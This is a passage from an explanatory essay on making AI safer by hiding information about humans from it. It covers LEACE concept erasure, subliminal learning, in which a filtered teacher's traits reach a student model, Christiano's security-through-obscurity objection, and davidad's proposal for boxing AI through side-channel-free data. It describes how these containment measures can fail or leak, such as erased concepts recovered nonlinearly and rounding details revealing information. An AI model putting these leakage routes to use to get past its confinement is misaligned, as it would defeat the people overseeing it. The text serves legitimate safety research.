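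Suppose a developer wants to hide whether a beginner or an expert wrote a program. Let x be the model's activity on one program, μ the average over all programs, δ the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ the matrix that describes how the numbers vary together. LEACE then replaces x with

x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This makes the two averages equal. It changes the activity less than any other linear adjustment that would equalize them, so it should do little damage to everything else.

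A more flexible classifier may still find the concept. For example, beginners' programs might produce the activity (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and experts' programs (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every beginner's program and −1 for every expert's. The later layers of a neural network can do this kind of calculation.

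LEACE also needs labelled examples of each value of the concept. A developer can find programs by beginners and by experts, but can't find programs by programmers who never forget anything, because people wrote all of them. LEACE can therefore hide differences between people but not what they have in common.

### Replacement data written by machines

Instead of cleaning human data, a developer could have an AI write new data and keep only what looks free of human content. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that makes this less safe than it sounds. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the experiment:

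1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" far more often than before.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depends mostly on a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. A filter that looks for words about cats can't find these places. Abilities can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, though it remained far behind the teacher.

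Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same trained network, or base model. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation, a student that imitates any of the teacher's outputs also becomes more like the teacher in other ways if both had the same starting weights.

Later results disagree about this condition:

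| Study | Teacher and student from different base models |
|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) | No transfer of a love of cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models |
| *Beyond Owls* | No gain in letter counting |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) | A Llama student named cats in a few per cent of answers, compared with 57–80% for a student that shared the teacher's base |
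| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Transfer without shared starting weights, training text, size or architecture |

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained the whole student instead of a small add-on to it, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation changed. The *Tracing* paper found that the effect doesn't require such an add-on.

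A shared base model would be a problem for a domain-restricted AI even without subliminal learning, because a student that started from a general model would already contain information about people. A developer would have to train the student from scratch, and most of the evidence suggests that little would then pass through the numbers. Code written by a general model is a bigger concern, since it can contain visible password rules and English names.

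### Should safety depend on hiding facts?

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considered hiding information about people as a way to make an AI answer honestly. He thought some leakage was inevitable, because human artifacts show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

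Christiano's broader objection is that this would be security through obscurity, which is engineers' term for a system that is safe only as long as attackers don't know how it works. Engineers prefer to rely on a secret key, which they can replace if it leaks. Facts about people are more like the design than the key, since nobody can change how human memory works after an AI has figured it out. AI systems also get better at inferring such facts over time. Christiano therefore preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people, though he might return to hiding information if everything else failed.

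This is a strong argument against making ignorance the only safeguard. It is weaker against using ignorance as one of several safeguards, or against Drexler's knowledge metering, which would also control what a system retains between tasks.

The AI safety researcher who writes as davidad thinks developers can do better than obscurity if they choose data by a much stricter test. In *Side-channels*, he proposes using only inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms followed different laws. In terms of probability, the test is

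P(data | our world) = P(data | other world)

Data that pass leave the odds between the two worlds exactly where they were, however cleverly a system reasons.

davidad's second condition is that the computer give the system no clock, network or source of randomness. The system would then be computing a fixed mathematical function, and could learn about the outside only from its inputs. Memory errors could in principle let something in, but he cites rates of 0.2 to 20 errors per billion hours of machine time. Training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million hours, so the expected number of errors is at most 0.06, and they would be random anyway.

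Some commenters weren't convinced. One pointed out that the way computers store decimals reflects many small choices, such as how many digits to keep and whether to allow a negative zero, each of which adds a few bits of information. Rounding errors could even show that eight processors had shared in adding up a list. davidad replied that binary arithmetic is probably common wherever anyone builds computers, and that developers should filter out the odder details.

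The best example davidad gives of data that pass is the games a program plays against itself to learn Go. Even these carry some trace of humans, because people invented the game and chose its 19-by-19 board (older boards were 17-by-17). A simulator that throws together randomly shaped solid objects would be more useful to engineers, but davidad accepts that it is riskier.

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* adopts both conditions and predicts that they would not reduce performance. A critic replied that the prediction can't be right for useful work. To design a faster computer chip, an AI needs to know how present factories operate, what tools are for sale and what the customer wants, preferably from a conversation in English. To build the factory, it would also have to buy land and apply for permits. The critic thought that, at best, a few very narrow parts of such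 a project would look the same in a universe with different physics. The post's author conceded that this might be a big problem, but still wanted experiments on how much a restricted system could do.

A milder test would keep our physics and replace only the human makers. Theorems generated from simple axioms would nearly pass, as would simulations of crystals nobody chose for their usefulness. Most chip design would still fail, because the factories and tools are human-made and the customers are human.
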